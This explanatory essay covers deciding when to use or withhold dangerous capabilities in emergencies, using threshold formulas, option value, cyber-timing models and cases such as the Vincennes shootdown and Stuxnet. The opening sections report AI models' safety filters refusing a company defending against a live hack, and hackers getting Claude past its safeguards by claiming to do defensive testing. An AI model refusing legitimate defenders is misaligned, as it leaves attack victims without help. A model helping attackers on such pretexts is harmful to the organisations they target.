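# Deciding when to deploy or withhold a dangerous capability in an emergency

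## What is being decided, and what makes an emergency different?

Governments, companies and other organizations sometimes hold a capability that could prevent a disaster but could also cause one, such as a nuclear weapon, a stock of unpatched software flaws or an advanced AI model. They have to decide whether to use it, let others use it or withhold it, and in an emergency they have to decide before they know all the facts. In October 2026, OpenCode, a company that makes a popular coding tool, needed a capability that others controlled. Hackers attacked it for 48 hours without a break, and its staff turned for help to frontier models, which were among the most capable AI models at the time. According to an opinion piece by two Yale law students in Mint, the models helped at first, but then their safety filters came on and they refused to help further.

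The companies that run such models can mistakenly turn away a defender, as happened to OpenCode, or help an attacker who claims to be a defender, as happened at the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers, whom the company believes to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, told its model Claude that their work was defensive testing. They tried to break into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

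Looser filters make the first mistake rarer and the second more common, and stricter filters do the reverse. To reduce both, a company needs a better way to tell the two kinds of caller apart. Victims of attacks have found this missing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the AI-sharing platform published after a break-in that July, complains of filters that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

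### Three definitions

A *dangerous capability* is a means of action that could avert serious harm but could also cause it, through misuse, accident or retaliation. AI developers often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean only harmful abilities. The wider sense is more useful here because a capability that could only do harm would pose no dilemma. Anthropic argues that the abilities that served the hackers also make Claude valuable for defence. The company sells Claude, so it has an interest in the argument. But OpenCode and Hugging Face had no such interest, and they sought the same abilities during an attack.

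An *emergency* is a situation that threatens serious harm and leaves too little time to resolve the main uncertainties before acting. That time may be minutes for a warship's captain or weeks for a health ministry. Preparation can turn an emergency into an ordinary decision. If an AI company had checked OpenCode's identity a month before the attack, it would already have resolved its main uncertainty, which was whether the caller was really the victim. The attack would still have been an emergency for OpenCode, but close to routine for the company.

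To *withhold* a capability is to keep it available but not use it, release it or grant access to it, for now or for good. A government that dismantles its warheads is not withholding them, because it no longer has them. Those who withhold a capability can still respond in other ways. A navy that holds its fire can send radio warnings, and a company that keeps a model to itself can tell the victim of a cyberattack which systems to disconnect.

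### Four choices that people run together

Arguments about whether to "deploy" a capability often confuse four separate choices: building it, announcing it, granting access to it, and using it. Nuclear weapons show that a state can make some of these choices without making the others. Most outside observers believe Israel has built a nuclear arsenal, which it has never declared. Under nuclear sharing, the United States stations nuclear bombs on the territory of allies, whose forces take part in planning and training for their use. Each bomb has a lock that prevents it from arming without a code, and the United States keeps the codes, so the allies have some access but cannot use the bombs on their own. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though several have built and announced them.

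Each choice has its own consequences, even if the later ones never follow. Building the capability creates something that others can steal. Announcing it may deter or alarm an enemy, and lets everyone know that it is possible. Granting access gives the next decision to someone else, whose judgement and security then matter as much as the holder's.

Announcing a software flaw can disrupt websites even if the announcer never attacks them. According to Mint, the AI company OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The US National Security Agency urged businesses to fix the flaws at once or take their sites offline, and Canada, the UK and at least seven other countries took government websites down as a precaution. Such an announcement warns defenders, but it also alerts attackers, who may be able to exploit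 the flaws before defenders fix them.

A holder can also lose control of these choices one at a time. *AI #162*, a spring 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, said that leaks had revealed an unreleased Anthropic model called Mythos, which the company believed to be a step change in cyber capability. Anthropic therefore lost the choice of when to announce the model. When the company released Mythos, it tightly restricted access, but Fortune (2026) reported that members of a Discord group, one of them linked to an outside vendor of Anthropic's, got in the same day. A plan to give a capability only to approved users should therefore include an estimate of who else will get it.

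### What makes the emergency choice hard

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had mistaken the plane for a fighter about to attack his ship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes a decision of this kind in unusual detail. The captain's first problem was a lack of time. The plane was in the air for about seven minutes. When he learned of the possible threat, he had less than five minutes left, and the plane was covering five or six miles a minute.

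The captain also received inaccurate warnings. The crew picked up what looked like a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft near the airport, and labelled the airliner an F-14. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member told him that the plane was descending, as an attacker might. It was climbing, and the ship's sensors had correctly recorded the climb.

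Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted in his endorsement of the inquiry that better information would have saved the airliner. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the plane would have kept its earlier one, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted no differently. Crowe was defending a fellow officer, and Iran's government called the shooting reckless. If he was right, the crew's initial assumption of hostility came close to determining their decision, because nothing that reached them in those few minutes was strong enough to overturn it.

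An earlier attack had shaped that assumption. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors when it fired two missiles into another American ship, the frigate USS Stark, which did not fire back. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement and impressed on commanders that they did not have to wait for an attack before responding. That precedent shaped the next emergency, less than fourteen months later, when the Vincennes made the opposite error and fired on a plane full of civilians. If a navy writes its rules only to prevent failures to fire on real attackers, the rules will tend to produce mistaken attacks like this one.

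Software, like missiles, can have effects that cannot be undone. Anthropic needed ten days to map the full extent of the 2025 spying campaign, and it banned the hackers' accounts as it found them. The bans ended the hackers' access but could not bring back the private data they had already copied. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't even end access, because anyone can download the weights and run the model. People usually bring up irreversibility as a reason to hold back, and often it is one, but not always. Holding back can also lead to deaths, and those on the Stark were as final as those on the airliner.

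Finally, other parties react. The United States and Russia each keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within about fifteen minutes of an order, because each has feared that the other might destroy its forces in a first strike. Suppose one of them receives a doubtful warning and raises its readiness further, purely as a precaution. Officers on the other side can see the preparations but not the motive, so they have to consider doing the same. The precaution has made an attack more likely and left both governments with less time.

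### Expected value

A standard way to compare two courses of action with uncertain results is to calculate the *expected value* of each, which means multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability and adding these up. The results here are harms, so the lower total is better.

In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a threat is real. If the threat is real and nobody stops it, it will do 100 units of harm, measured in lives, millions of dollars or whatever else the government cares about. The government has a capability that would stop a real threat 80% of the time. Using it always does 20 units of harm, even if the threat is a false alarm.

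Withhold: 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of expected harm

Use: 20 + (0.3 × 0.2 × 100) = 26 units of expected harm

Use comes out slightly ahead, but this depends on the probability that the threat is real. If that probability is 20% rather than 30%, the expected loss is 20 units from withholding and 24 from use, so withholding becomes the better choice. The government should change its mind at some probability between the two. People who disagree about whether to act may therefore disagree only about whether the warning is 20% or 30% likely to be true, and hardly anyone can tell those apart in an emergency.

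The totals are averages, and no outcome in this example involves 26 units of harm. If the government withholds the capability, it will suffer either nothing (with a 70% chance) or 100. If it uses the capability, it will suffer at least 20, with a 6% chance of suffering 120 because the threat is real and the capability fails. A minister could understand all this and still prefer the option that probably results in no harm, or might refuse any option that could lead to 120. Expected value assumes that a harm twice as large is exactly twice as bad, which is reasonable for losses that an organisation can absorb and face again next year but much more doubtful for losses that would destroy it.

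The method usefully separates the quality of a decision from its outcome. A government that uses the capability at a probability of 30% and then discovers a false alarm has done 20 units of harm for no benefit, but it may still have chosen correctly. Crowe argued similarly that the captain of the Vincennes had no other prudent course, given what he believed at the time. That argument is sound but incomplete, because the captain's beliefs rested partly on a false report about altitude when the ship's instruments had the correct figure. Anyone judging such a decision should also ask how the decision-maker arrived at the probabilities and whether a better estimate was possible in the time available.

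### When the other side is choosing too

The calculation above treats the 30% as fixed. This is reasonable if the threat is a flood, because the chance that a river rises does not depend on whether the authorities plan to open the floodgates. Problems of this sort are *decisions under uncertainty*, in which the person choosing does not know the state of the world but faces no opponent who will respond to the choice.

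A *game*, in the technical sense, is a situation in which at least two parties choose and the result for each depends on what the others do. Each party therefore has to predict what the others will do, knowing that they are trying to predict its choice too. A party can no longer look up the probabilities or estimate them in advance, because they depend partly on its own choice and on what the others expect that choice to be.

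The AI company with its two possible errors is in a game, because the rule it adopts changes who asks for help. If nine out of ten people who ask it for emergency help are real victims, and that share is treated as fixed, the case for helping everyone who asks looks strong. But once the company adopts that rule and people learn of it, attackers who would not have applied before start applying, because a false story now works. The share of real victims could soon fall to six out of ten, or three. The original figure was accurate only for how people behaved under the old rule.

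Attackers also adapt to strict rules. An article in Mint claims that they avoid the filters on commercial models by using open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If every attacker did this, the filters would stop only defenders. The claim is too sweeping, since the hackers that Anthropic caught were using a commercial model and had gone to some trouble to deceive it. Still, the benefit of withholding a capability depends on what attackers do after a refusal, and a company cannot learn that from the request alone.

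The players in a game need not be enemies. Neither the United States nor the airliner's crew wanted the airliner to be mistaken for an attacker and shot down. In September 1987 the US had issued a notice telling aircraft in the Persian Gulf to be ready to identify themselves, and warning that those which did not might be at risk. The notice was meant to help distinguish innocent pilots, who would answer, from hostile ones, so that a pilot who stayed silent was more likely to be hostile. On the day of the shootdown, most of the cruiser's calls went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and its crew probably thought the rest were meant for another plane, so they did not know they were being called. The captain followed the reasoning behind the notice and took their silence as a sign of hostility.

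## When is it better to use the capability now than to wait?

In the earlier example, the government should withhold its capability if the threat is 20% likely to be real and use it if the threat is 30% likely. The probability at which it should switch is the *threshold probability*. This is simple to calculate if we assume that the threat's probability, like the flood's, does not depend on what the government decides.

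Four quantities go into it. The probability that the threat is real is p, and the harm it will do if nobody stops it is L. *Effectiveness*, or e, is the probability that use averts the harm, given that the threat is real. The *cost of use*, or K, is the expected harm that use does whether or not the threat was real, including any retaliation. The expected harms are then:

Withhold: p × L

Use: K + p × (1 − e) × L

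Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both totals leaves peL on one side and K on the other. Use is better when K is smaller than peL, which is the harm that use can be expected to prevent. Dividing by eL gives the rule:

Use if p > K / (eL)

For the government in the example, the threshold is 20 / (0.8 × 100), or 25%. Suppose it instead has a weaker capability that is 0.6 effective against the same threat and causes 15 units of harm. The threshold is still 25%, since 15 / (0.6 × 100) = 0.25. But if the threat is 50% likely, using the stronger capability reduces expected harm by a net 20 units, compared with 15 for the weaker one. The government can therefore use the threshold to decide whether using a capability is better than doing nothing, but not to choose between two capabilities.

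From here on, the example is the weaker capability, with L = 100, e = 0.6 and K = 15. If K doubled to 30, the threshold would double to 50%. If K rose above 60, the threshold would exceed 100%, and the government should not use the capability even if the threat were certainly real.

### The same rule in medicine

Doctors face this choice when they suspect a disease and can't confirm it. Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should treat, test or do neither in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes their framework using B, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H, the net harm of treating someone who does not. With no test available, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above H / (H + B).

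This formula looks different from K / (eL) because K is the harm from side effects to anyone treated, sick or healthy, while H counts that harm only for the healthy. For the sick, it is already subtracted from the benefit B. In the running example, H is 15 and B is 60 − 15 = 45, so the threshold is 15 / (15 + 45), or 25% as before. Someone who forgot to subtract the side effects and used 60 for B would get a threshold of 20% and act too readily.

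A test splits the single threshold in two. Below the *testing threshold*, even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, even a negative result would leave it likely enough to treat, so the doctor should treat at once. Testing makes sense only in between. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas:

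Testing threshold: fH / (fH + dB)

Test-treatment threshold: (1 − f)H / ((1 − f)H + (1 − d)B)

Here d is the share of real cases that the test detects and f is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Suppose the government in the example can make a quick, free check that catches 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 10% of false alarms. The formulas then give thresholds of about 4% and 75%. If the probability that the threat is real falls between them, the government should check first and follow the result. Without the check, it would have used the capability at any probability above 25%. The crew of the Vincennes had such a check available, because their ship's instruments showed the aircraft's altitude, and reading it correctly would have taken very little of the time they had.

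Doctors tend to want a higher probability of disease before treating than these calculations require. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of tuberculosis and found that, because the untreated disease is so dangerous, the calculated threshold for treatment is a probability of around 2–3%. Most of the doctors in these studies said they would not treat below 20–50%. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, the average answer was 52.5%. Their estimates of the separate risks produced much the same calculated threshold as published figures did, so the gap seems to come from how they combined the risks into a decision. One possible reason is that they felt worse about a death caused by an unnecessary drug than about a death from untreated disease. Adding cost and regret to the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

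Doctors act on less certainty when a case is urgent. In a study that gave South African clinicians hypothetical HIV patients with possible tuberculosis, the probability of tuberculosis at which they would start treatment was about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. An official who relies on instinct might therefore demand too much certainty in a slow-moving emergency and much less in a fast one. Officials can also be biased toward acting before an emergency begins, as the Navy was when it rewrote its rules after the attack on the Stark.

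### What a delay is worth

So far the government has had to choose between using the capability now and never using it, but it can often wait. Suppose the threat is 50% likely to be real, and within a day the government will know for certain whether it is. Using the capability now reduces expected harm by 0.5 × 60 − 15 = 15 units. If the government waits, it will cause the 15 units of harm that come from using the capability only if the threat is real.

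If the capability still worked as well after the delay, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (60 − 15) = 22.5 units, compared with 15 for using it now. But it may work less well by then, because the flood has reached the first houses or the hackers have copied half the files. With an effectiveness of e′ after the delay, waiting is worth 0.5 × (100e′ − 15), which exceeds 15 only if e′ is above 0.45. The government therefore does better to wait for certainty if the delay reduces the capability's effectiveness by less than a quarter.

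How much it can afford to lose depends heavily on how confident it already is:

| Probability that the threat is real | Value of using the capability now | Effectiveness needed after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 15 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 39 | 0.58 |

If the government is 90% confident, it should wait only if the delay would do almost no harm, because the news will probably confirm what it already believes. At 30% confidence, it should wait even if the capability would lose more than half its effectiveness.

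News is rarely so conclusive. If a day's delay brings only a report that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the threat is real, the effectiveness needed at a probability of 50% rises from 0.45 to 0.5. If it brings no news, waiting has no advantage unless the capability becomes less harmful to use or more effective. People who argue for delay should be able to name what they expect to learn and when. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes a similar point and adds that delay can mean missing the moment when action would have worked. That danger grows if officials postpone the decision one day at a time. Each delay may seem minor compared with the value of the news expected tomorrow, but if the news keeps failing to arrive, the capability will eventually be useless.

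### Option value

Economists use *option value* to mean the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers introduced the idea for irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) dealt with developing natural land, which nobody can later restore. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

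*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives a two-period version of the argument. Two planners both leave a piece of land undeveloped today. The first also decides today, based on averages, whether to develop it later. The second waits to learn what the land is worth before deciding. The second planner's expected result is at least as good, because she can pick the better use in each case, while the first has to pick one use for all cases. The difference between their expected results is the option value.

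In the running example, using the capability is worth +45 if the threat is real and −15 if it isn't, while withholding it is worth 0 either way. If each case has a 50% chance, a planner who must decide before knowing the facts does best by using it, with an expected gain of 15. A planner who can wait for the facts without losing effectiveness would use it only if the threat is real, which raises the expected gain to 22.5. The option value of waiting is therefore 7.5, which equals the loss from using the capability in a false alarm (15) multiplied by the chance of a false alarm (50%).

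Fisher shows that waiting has this value only if the planner learns something in the meantime and is still free to postpone. A government that has publicly promised to strike at noon gains little from a report that arrives at eleven, unless it is prepared to break the promise.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act now, as the deaths on the Stark showed. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that work in opposite directions. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back, which is a reason to wait until it is clearer how harmful the pollution is. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone is sure. In Pindyck's basic model, greater uncertainty about future damage raises the level of damage at which society should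 act. He also cites work by the economist Charles Kolstad in which uncertainty could favour either acting sooner or waiting when both kinds of irreversibility were present.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in some sense irreversible. It is more useful to ask how hard it would be to undo the results of using a dangerous capability, and how hard it would be to undo the results of withholding it.

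### Capabilities that may only work once

The option value above comes from learning whether the threat is real. Even if the threat is certain, waiting can still make sense because using a capability can destroy it. If a government breaks into a computer through a secret software vulnerability, the victim may find and patch the flaw, and the government will not have it for a more serious crisis. But if the government waits too long, someone else may find and patch the flaw anyway.

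Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), built a simple model of this problem. Each year the holder sees the current stakes, s, which measure how much it would gain by using the capability now. It doesn't know future stakes, but it knows how likely each level is. It picks a minimum, T, and uses the capability whenever the stakes are at least that high. *Persistence*, or P, is the probability that a capability left unused now will still work in the next period. *Stealth*, or a capital S, is the probability that a capability used now will still work in the next period. The value of holding the capability, V, is then:

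V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that this year's stakes are high enough for the holder to act. If they are, the holder gains G(T), the average stakes in the years when it acts. With probability S, nobody discovers the capability and the holder still has it next year, when it is worth V. If the stakes are too low, the holder gains nothing now and has the same capability next year with probability P. Axelrod and Iliev set the discount factor w at 0.9, so a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today.

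A simple rule follows from comparing the two choices in a given year. Using the capability brings s + wSV, and saving it brings wPV. The holder should therefore use it when:

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the capability, which is the extra risk of losing it, P − S, multiplied by what it would have been worth next year. If use adds nothing to that risk, the expected loss is zero and the holder should use the capability at every opportunity.

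Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.2, the holder does best to act on a 3 or higher. It then acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average when it does, so:

V = (2/3 × 4.5) / (1 − 0.72 + 2/3 × 0.54) = 3 / 0.64 ≈ 4.69

Using the capability gives up 0.54 × 4.69, or about 2.5, in expected future value, which confirms that the holder should act on a 3 but not on a 2. If persistence rises to 0.95, an unused capability is more likely to survive. Its value rises to about 5.18 and the loss from using it to about 3.5, so the holder should wait for a 4. Greater stealth favors acting sooner. With persistence back at 0.8 and stealth raised to 0.6, the holder should act on a 2.

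The range of possible stakes also affects whether to wait. If the stakes never change, the holder has nothing to wait for and should act at once. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that criminals who sell stolen card details are in this position. In international politics, the worst crises matter far more than ordinary ones, which Axelrod and Iliev represent by replacing the faces of the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.2, the holder should then save the capability for a 16 or a 32, and so act in one year out of three instead of one out of two. They warn that a country that has seen only minor attacks should therefore not assume that its enemies have nothing worse, since those enemies may be saving their more dangerous capabilities.

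The threshold rule should also include the expected future value lost by using the capability now. The government in the running example should act only if its expected gain now, peL − K, exceeds that loss, w(P − S)V. Suppose its capability has the persistence and stealth of the first die example and would be worth 20 units in later emergencies. The loss is then 10.8 units, and the threshold probability rises from 25% to 43%.

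Persistence is probably lower now than when Axelrod and Iliev wrote. They cited evidence that researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, which would put persistence close to 1. AI models can now search for flaws too, and OpenAI recently found two in PHP this way. Axelrod and Iliev argued that more searching would lower persistence, and that holders should act at lower stakes when persistence is lower. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore lead governments to use their stockpiled flaws sooner.

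### Stuxnet and other cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four episodes. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It is usually attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally accepted responsibility. The worm's persistence was probably low, because it relied on four *zero-day* flaws (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about), and a patch for any of them could have hampered it. Its stealth was good, because it damaged the machines in short bursts and hid the changes from the control panel, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high for the attackers, since delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favour early use, and the attackers did use the worm early.

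The worm then spread beyond its target, and people elsewhere found it. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed Iran by about six months. It also broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, though it had the benefit of alerting operators of power plants and pipelines everywhere to the danger. The attackers may have given these effects too little weight, and so underestimated K in the threshold rule, because they did not expect the code to escape.

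Soon afterwards, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that reached 30,000 workstations. Aramco noticed quickly and finished cleaning up within four days. An attack with so little stealth makes sense only if the stakes are high, and Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran's leaders wanted to show at once that they would not be passive. The third case is routine Chinese spying on foreign companies, which China denies. Here the stakes were modest and victims often detected the hackers. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the hackers expected their methods to go out of date soon, or thought careless targets would not notice.

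Axelrod and Iliev judge only one of the four decisions to be a mistake, and it did not involve computers. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which produced 97% of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, cut off exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that it could not do this again. China's hold on the market might have lasted for years if left unused, but was bound to weaken after use, so the model implies that China should have been very patient. Axelrod and Iliev doubt that the captain's release was worth weakening that hold.

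These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, because nobody measured persistence, stealth or stakes beforehand. If a state acts early, an analyst can always explain this by assuming that its leaders saw high stakes or expected the capability to expire. The rare-earth case is more persuasive because other countries' behaviour before and after the cutoff gives some independent evidence that persistence was high and stealth low.

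In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that "stakes" is too vague to be useful, since politicians in a tense period regard every situation as high-stakes. They add that the model has no separate term for losses after discovery, such as the damage to relations with Germany when the bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone came to light. Their own version drops the stakes and finds the best date to act, given how gains and losses change over time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, it is best to act immediately or never, because waiting can't improve the balance and only gives the target time to patch the flaw.

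They then let the gains rise and fall at random, and the results are harder to interpret. In one set of simulations, larger swings favoured acting earlier. In their version of Stuxnet, larger swings reduced the share of runs in which immediate use was best from 100% to about 35%. The method also overstates how well a decision-maker could do, because in each run they picked the date that turned out best, which nobody could have known in advance. Their objection that today's stakes affect tomorrow's is stronger. Axelrod and Iliev assume that each year's stakes are independent of the last, but a government on the second day of a crisis has good reason to expect a third. Axelrod and Iliev accept that their assumption is less suitable over very short periods, and most emergencies are short.

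### Objections to calculating at all

In an emergency, all these numbers are guesses, but even rough guesses can settle some cases. If an analyst thinks that effectiveness is between 0.4 and 0.8 and the harm from using the capability is between 10 and 20, the threshold could be anywhere from 12.5% to 50%. The government should then act if everyone agrees that the threat is at least 60% likely, and hold back if everyone agrees that it is below 10%. Between those figures, the calculation still shows which estimate would be most worth improving.

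Small errors in estimating the probability also matter less than they seem to. In the running example, using the capability at a probability of 20% raises expected harm by 3 units compared with withholding it, and using it at 30% lowers expected harm by 3 units. Officials who mistake one probability for the other therefore add only 3 units of expected harm. Errors are dangerous when they are large and all point the same way, as the false reports on the Vincennes did.

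Double counting can produce a large error without anyone noticing. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about it in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. Suppose an attack is 80% likely, and half of such attacks would fail anyway. An analyst can allow for the failures by halving either the probability p to 40% or the harm L to 50. Either way, using the capability prevents 24 units of expected harm, which outweighs its downside of 15. If one office halves the probability and another halves the harm, the benefit appears to be only 12, and the government wrongly withholds the capability.

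People who distrust the probabilities may prefer a rule that ignores them, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In the running example, the worst result of withholding is a harm of 100. The worst result of using the capability is 115, because it might fail against a real threat and also do its own damage. Under this rule, they would withhold the capability even if the threat were 99% likely, although the expected harm would then be 99 from withholding and about 55 from use. If the capability could never fail, the worst result of using it would be 15, and the same rule would require using it even if the threat were 1% likely.

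A related rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. A government can regret using the capability by at most 15 units, but can regret withholding it by as much as 85. Under this rule it should always use the capability, whereas the worst-case rule requires withholding it. The right choice is therefore still open to dispute even without probabilities. Both rules also give the same answer whether the threat is 1% or 99% likely, which is harder to defend than using a rough guess at the probability.

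Catastrophic harms are a more serious difficulty. Suppose that using the capability carries, on top of its usual harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm. This adds 10 units to the expected harm of use and raises the threshold from 25% to 42%. If the chance is 1 in 100, it adds 100 units, and the government should never use the capability. The decision therefore depends on distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, which nobody can do reliably for something that has never happened. The threat itself may also be catastrophic. If there is a 1% chance that a real threat will do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the original 25% threshold falls to about 13%.

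Defenders of the method can reply that it need not treat a harm twice as large as twice as bad. Under *expected utility* theory, the decision-maker can give extra weight to large harms and then average the weighted results. According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, no other known theory meets every mathematical axiom of rational choice, though critics dispute some of the axioms. Extra weight on large harms does not always favour caution. If the government in the running example squares each harm, so that 100 is a hundred times as bad as 10, its threshold drops from 25% to about 5%. This is because using the capability makes the worst outcome slightly worse but a very bad outcome much less likely.

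Comparing expected harms doesn't help when nobody can estimate one of the probabilities involved. A government could first rule out any option that it thinks has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then compare expected harms among the rest. This still requires an estimate, but officials can debate it and set the limit before an emergency, when they have more time and less at stake in the answer. The limit stops helping if withholding the capability would also exceed it, because the government then has to compare two catastrophic risks using the same poor estimates.

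## How does an adversary's likely response change the choice?

The 25% threshold in the running example assumes that nobody retaliates, so K, the expected harm from using the capability, is 15 units. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an adversary will retaliate and do 100 units of harm. This adds 20 units to K, which rises to 35, and the threshold becomes 35 / 60, or about 58%. The government should then no longer act on a warning that is probably false. If the chance of retaliation is above 45%, K exceeds the 60 units of harm that use can prevent, and the government should hold back even when it is certain of the threat. JASON, a group of scientists advising the US government, gave great weight to retaliation when it considered the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

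The 20% can change, because the adversary's choice depends partly on what it expects next. Its leaders may not retaliate if they believe the attack is over, but may do so while they still can if they expect another. The value of p can change too. If the leaders know that the government will use its capability once its confidence reaches 58%, and suspect that it has already reached 60%, they may decide to attack first.

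### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to shoot out of the same fear. Schelling asked whether two rational players could become "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". He reprinted his analysis as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

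Two hypothetical governments must each choose whether to strike or hold. The table gives the results for one of them, and the other's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other government holds | The other government strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This government holds | 0 | −100 |
| This government strikes | −20 | −80 |

The *first-strike advantage* is the difference between acting first and being acted against first, which here is 80 units. Even so, both governments do best if both hold. Whether a government should strike depends on q, the probability it gives to a strike by the other:

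Hold: −100q

Strike: −20(1 − q) − 80q = −20 − 60q

Striking is better if q, the probability that the other government is about to attack, is above 0.5. A needless strike makes the outcome 20 units worse, and a strike against a government that is about to attack makes it 20 units better. The threshold is therefore 20 / (20 + 20), calculated in the same way as the doctor's treatment threshold.

The same two governments, with the same aims, can therefore end up at peace or at war. Both hold and lose nothing if each expects the other to hold, but if each expects a strike, both strike and lose 80, which confirms what each expected.

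Schelling found that small fears of attack do not build on each other if both governments are rational and both know the initial risks. Each government might worry that the other will attack through accident or madness, then that the other has the same worry, and so on, but these further layers of fear add nothing. Suppose each has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason. That is below 50%, so neither should strike out of fear, and each knows that the other has no reason to. But if one government's chance is 60%, the other should strike. The first government can work this out, so it should strike too, and war is certain. In this model, each side's chance of attacking either stays where it started or jumps to 100%.

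Schelling got a gradual spiral only when he changed how the players respond. Two frightened people may each become more likely to shoot by accident as the other grows more nervous. Governments can enter the same kind of spiral even if nobody is nervous, because their warning systems are imperfect. Officers may mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull. With given equipment, they can make one mistake less likely only by making the other more likely, and an AI company faces the same trade-off when it sets its filters. When officers think an attack has become more likely, they demand less evidence before responding, as the US Navy did after the attack on the Stark. That makes them more dangerous to the other side, whose officers then have reason to demand less evidence too.

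How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5%, for an attack by mistake, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 50%, where the governments in the table have as much reason to strike deliberately as to hold.

Both sides would be safer if they waited for better evidence of an attack. Schelling doubted that they could enforce an agreement to wait, because neither can see how long the other's officers will wait to be sure. He thought they might do better to agree on things they can observe, such as improved warning equipment. The richer side might gain by paying for the other side's equipment.

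The model behind this reasoning leaves out a good deal. Real governments rarely know each other's probabilities, and they can negotiate, stall or back down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions under which nobody strikes despite a first-strike advantage. So a first-strike advantage is a warning sign, but it doesn't make war likely on its own.

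### "Use it or lose it"

A government that holds while the other strikes loses 100 units, partly because the strike destroys weapons it could have used in reply. Suppose it protects enough of them to cut this loss to 85. If the other is going to strike, striking first now reduces the government's loss by only 5 units, while a needless strike still loses it 20. It should therefore strike only if q is above 20 / (20 + 5), or 0.8.

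Leaders whose weapons would not survive an attack face a "use it or lose it" problem. They have to act on weaker suspicions, which gives their adversary more reason to suspect them of planning a strike. Protecting the weapons therefore helps the adversary too, since it no longer has to fear a strike from a government that is only 60% sure an attack is coming. In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, vulnerability lowers a weapon's persistence, and low persistence favours early use. But an adversary may destroy a weapon because it fears its use, whereas a software company patches a flaw whether or not anyone was about to exploit it.

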